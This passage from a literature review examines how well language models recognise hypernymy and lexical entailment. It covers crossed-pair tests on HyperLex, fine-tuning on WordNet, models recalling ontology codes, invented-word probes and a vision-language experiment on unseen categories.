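An early example is the work of Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk*, who asked GPT-3.5 and seven open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters about pairs of verbs. They took 380 related verb pairs from HyperLex and made an equal number of false ones by crossing them. In one version of the question, the model had to say whether "not y" entails "not x", which is logically the same as asking whether x entails y. Their precision and recall figures make it possible to calculate how many pairs of each kind a model accepted:

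| Model | Related pairs accepted | Crossed pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 24% |
| NeuralChat 7B | 42% | 4% |

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 accepted almost every pair, so they hardly used the match between the verbs. NeuralChat rejected nearly all the crossed pairs but also more than half of the related ones. Some of those rejections were correct, because Greco and colleagues counted all the related HyperLex pairs, even antonyms and co-hyponyms, as entailment.

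The wording of the question strongly affected the results. On WordNet verbs, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 63% with the negated question and 8% with one that described the relation without using the word "entail". The second question also required the model to put the verbs in order, which gave it more ways to be wrong. A low score on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

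More recently, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested crossed pairs in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. Before their main experiment, which involves images, they asked two small Qwen3 models 16,903 questions of the form "Is it true that a parrot is a type of bird?" They created crossed pairs for the 14,863 false questions by replacing the correct category with another from the same list. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", was 78.5 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 88.5 for the one with 1.7 billion, compared with 46.7 for always giving the more common answer.

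If that score pools all the questions, as the baseline suggests, the larger model accepted at most about 8% of the crossed pairs and at least 63% of the true ones. On the line that Levy and colleagues fitted in 2015, a classifier that accepts 63% of true pairs accepts 59% of crossed ones. So even a small language model can largely avoid the shortcut behind the 2015 result. But, like the earlier classifiers, it could reject most crossed pairs just by detecting that the two words are unrelated.

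In *LLM-Hype*, Ji, Shen and colleagues used false pairs that are harder to reject on those grounds: siblings in a taxonomy, true pairs in reverse, and categories that exclude each other. They took 200 pairs from three specialist taxonomies (environment, food and science) and from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. On the specialist pairs, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 rejected nearly all the false ones. Most of their errors were true pairs they failed to accept, often with technical terms such as "defoliation" and "seismic monitoring". Adding definitions to the question usually helped.

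Ji and colleagues then gave 12 models the 40 pairs that at least one model had got wrong, each with two prompts. GPT-4o was right in 87.5% of its answers, Gemini 2.5 in 86.25%, GPT-4 in 85% and GPT-3.5 in 60%. Since 29 of the 40 pairs were true, always answering "true" would have scored 72.5%. The top two models differ by one answer out of 80. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because its errors were among those used to choose the pairs.

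Gemini 2.5, from March 2025, is the newest large model in any of these tests, and Ji and colleagues did not use HyperLex or report a separate score for crossed pairs. None of these groups tested the leading models of late 2026. We cannot infer the limits of current systems from the errors that BERT, GPT-3.5 or an 8-billion-parameter Llama made under particular conditions.

### Fine-tuning a model on WordNet

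Moskvoretskii, Nikishina and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Creation, Enrichment and Evaluation of Taxonomic Graphs*, combined a language model with WordNet. Their TaxoLLaMA models are versions of Llama 2 that they trained further to name a word's hypernym, usually from the word and its definition. A newer version starts from Llama 3.1. To score a pair, they calculate the perplexity of y given x:

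perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(tᵢ | earlier text))

The n items tᵢ are the pieces of text that the model predicts. Perplexity is low when the model assigns them high probability, so lower perplexity means stronger entailment.

On HyperLex, TaxoLLaMA had a Spearman correlation of 0.702 with the human ratings on the lexical test split and 0.593 on the random one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call this a zero-shot result because they did not train on the ratings, but the model had trained on WordNet, which by their count contains 88% of HyperLex's words. The WordNet formula by Renner and colleagues scored 0.636 on the lexical split and 0.605 on the random one. So TaxoLLaMA has only a modest advantage over the resource it trained on, and only on the lexical split. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also list a version of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, that other researchers trained on the HyperLex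 ratings. Its best scores were 0.794 and 0.828, but its averages were only 0.658 and 0.638.

TaxoLLaMA's errors on HyperLex resemble those of older methods. It gave low perplexity to synonyms and paraphrases, where the two terms are close in meaning but neither is a type of the other, and high perplexity to pairs that depend on a less common meaning, such as a spade as a type of card.

To test generalisation, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained a variant without any of the words in their test tasks. They don't report its HyperLex score. When the task was to build a taxonomy from a list of terms, leaving out the test words made little difference:

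| Taxonomy | F1, full WordNet training | F1, test words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 44.6 | 42.4 |
| Environment | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| Food | 51.7 | 51.2 |

LEAR, by contrast, lost its entire gain on HyperLex when Glavaš and Vulić withheld the test words. The difference may be because TaxoLLaMA learned a general way of finding hypernyms, or because Llama had already learned many of the links from its original training text, so removing them from the extra training had little effect.

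Results on less familiar taxonomies are inconclusive. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested TaxoLLaMA on placing terms in a computer science taxonomy and a psychology taxonomy, where only about 5% of the terms are in WordNet. It scored about 7 on each, on a measure of how high the correct category ranks, compared with about 58 for the best specialised method. Further training on these taxonomies raised its scores to 25 and 30. But some of the reference answers are doubtful, such as "olfactory toxicity in fish" as a type of neuroscience.

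### What a lexical split cannot rule out

A lexical split applies only to the probe or fine-tuning data, not to the language model's pretraining text. WordNet is freely available online, and many of its links also appear in ordinary sentences. If the pretraining text contained "a jaguar is a mammal", the model may recall that fact even though neither "jaguar" nor "mammal" appears in the probe's training data.

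Older word vectors largely did not preserve which pairs of words had occurred together. A language model learns to predict a word from the words before it, so it can store those pairs.

*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of recall by testing whether models knew the codes that ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts, give to each concept. The Gene Ontology's code for "kidney development" is GO:0001822. These codes are arbitrary, so a model that produces the right one must have learned it from text. GPT-4 got 37% of the codes right for ICD-10, a classification of diseases, and 13% for the Gene Ontology, but about 1% for an ontology of anatomy and for a sample from Wikidata.

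GPT-4 recalled codes more accurately when they appeared with their concepts on more web pages. Bombieri and colleagues sorted the pairs of concept and code into 50 groups by how many web pages contained both. The Spearman correlation between a group's frequency and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. Averaging within groups tends to raise such correlations because it removes much of the variation between pairs. They infer that models learn these codes mainly from web pages that mention them, and only partly, if at all, from the ontologies.

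The experiment did not cover WordNet or type-of pairs. But if type-of pairs follow the same pattern, a model is most likely to recall the familiar pairs that make up most entailment benchmarks. Removing copies of WordNet from the training text would not solve this, because ordinary text also contains statements that dogs are animals.

Recall differs from the shortcut Levy and colleagues found, because a model that has stored the fact that a rifle is a weapon can reject (rifle, animal). Crossed pairs can therefore reveal that a classifier ignores x, but not whether a model infers entailment from how words are used or recalls a stored fact.

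### Made-up words and unseen categories

A model cannot recall what a made-up word means, because no earlier text contains its meaning. A researcher could invent the word "blicket", give a model the sentence "The blicket laid three eggs in its nest," and ask whether a blicket is an animal and whether it is a vehicle. For a second invented word, describing something with wheels and an engine, the correct answers are reversed. Each category is right for one word and wrong for the other, so a model that relies on the category name alone cannot answer all four questions correctly.

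The sentence has to be chosen carefully. "A blicket is a kind of sparrow" tests transitivity, because the model must combine a new link with the stored fact that sparrows are birds. It gives little evidence about whether the model can infer a category from context. The spelling of an invented word can also give clues, since models split unfamiliar words into pieces. A word ending in "-itis" would look like the name of a disease.

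Another approach is to keep a category out of training altogether, as Xu and colleagues did in their main experiment. They joined a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors. The encoder had learned from images without captions or labels. They left both networks unchanged and trained only a small network that converts image vectors into inputs for the language model.

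The images showed 1,216 kinds of things, such as parrots and koalas, grouped into 53 broader categories. During training, the system answered questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" In the strictest version, no training question contained any of the broader categories. Xu and colleagues then showed the system new images and asked, for example, whether there was a bird.

The system did better than chance on the broader categories with both Qwen3 models and with Llama 3.2. When Xu and colleagues replaced the trained language model with a randomly initialised one, the system still learned to recognise parrots but was close to chance on birds. The knowledge that connects parrots to birds must therefore have come from the language model's training on text. This control serves a similar purpose to the random vectors used by Weeds and colleagues.

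The connecting network had never trained on the word "bird", so it could not have memorised "bird" as a frequent correct answer. The false questions paired an image with a category that belonged to other images, so the network could not have succeeded by accepting every category word. The experiment therefore excludes the two main shortcuts identified in 2015, at least for the part of the system that Xu and colleagues trained.

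They then tested whether the system was applying a fixed rule, such as "if it is a crow, it is a bird". They shuffled the training labels so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. If the system had followed the rule, it would have called the kayaks and hummus birds, but its answers about the broader categories fell to chance. When they shuffled labels only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins, the system did about as well as it had with the correct labels. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave similar results.

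A smaller experiment separates the role of the words from that of the pictures. Xu and colleagues swapped all the labels of two categories, for example giving the names of birds to pictures of school supplies, so the pictures within each category still resembled each other. The system scored 51.5 on the broader categories with the swapped labels and 57.5 with the correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chance was 34.7. The system had evidently used the link between bird names and "bird" even though the pictures showed something else.

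Visual similarity still mattered a great deal, and across the 53 categories the system did better on those whose members look alike. The language model's score on text questions about a category did not predict the system's score on images of that category. A category such as "bird" may be easier partly because an image of a new bird resembles images the system has already learned to connect with bird names.

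The categories were new only to the connecting network. Qwen3's training text had already covered birds and parrots, so the experiment shows that knowledge from text can carry over to images, but not how the model acquired that knowledge. To find out whether a model can infer entailment for words that were not in its training text, researchers would still have to use invented words or control the training text.
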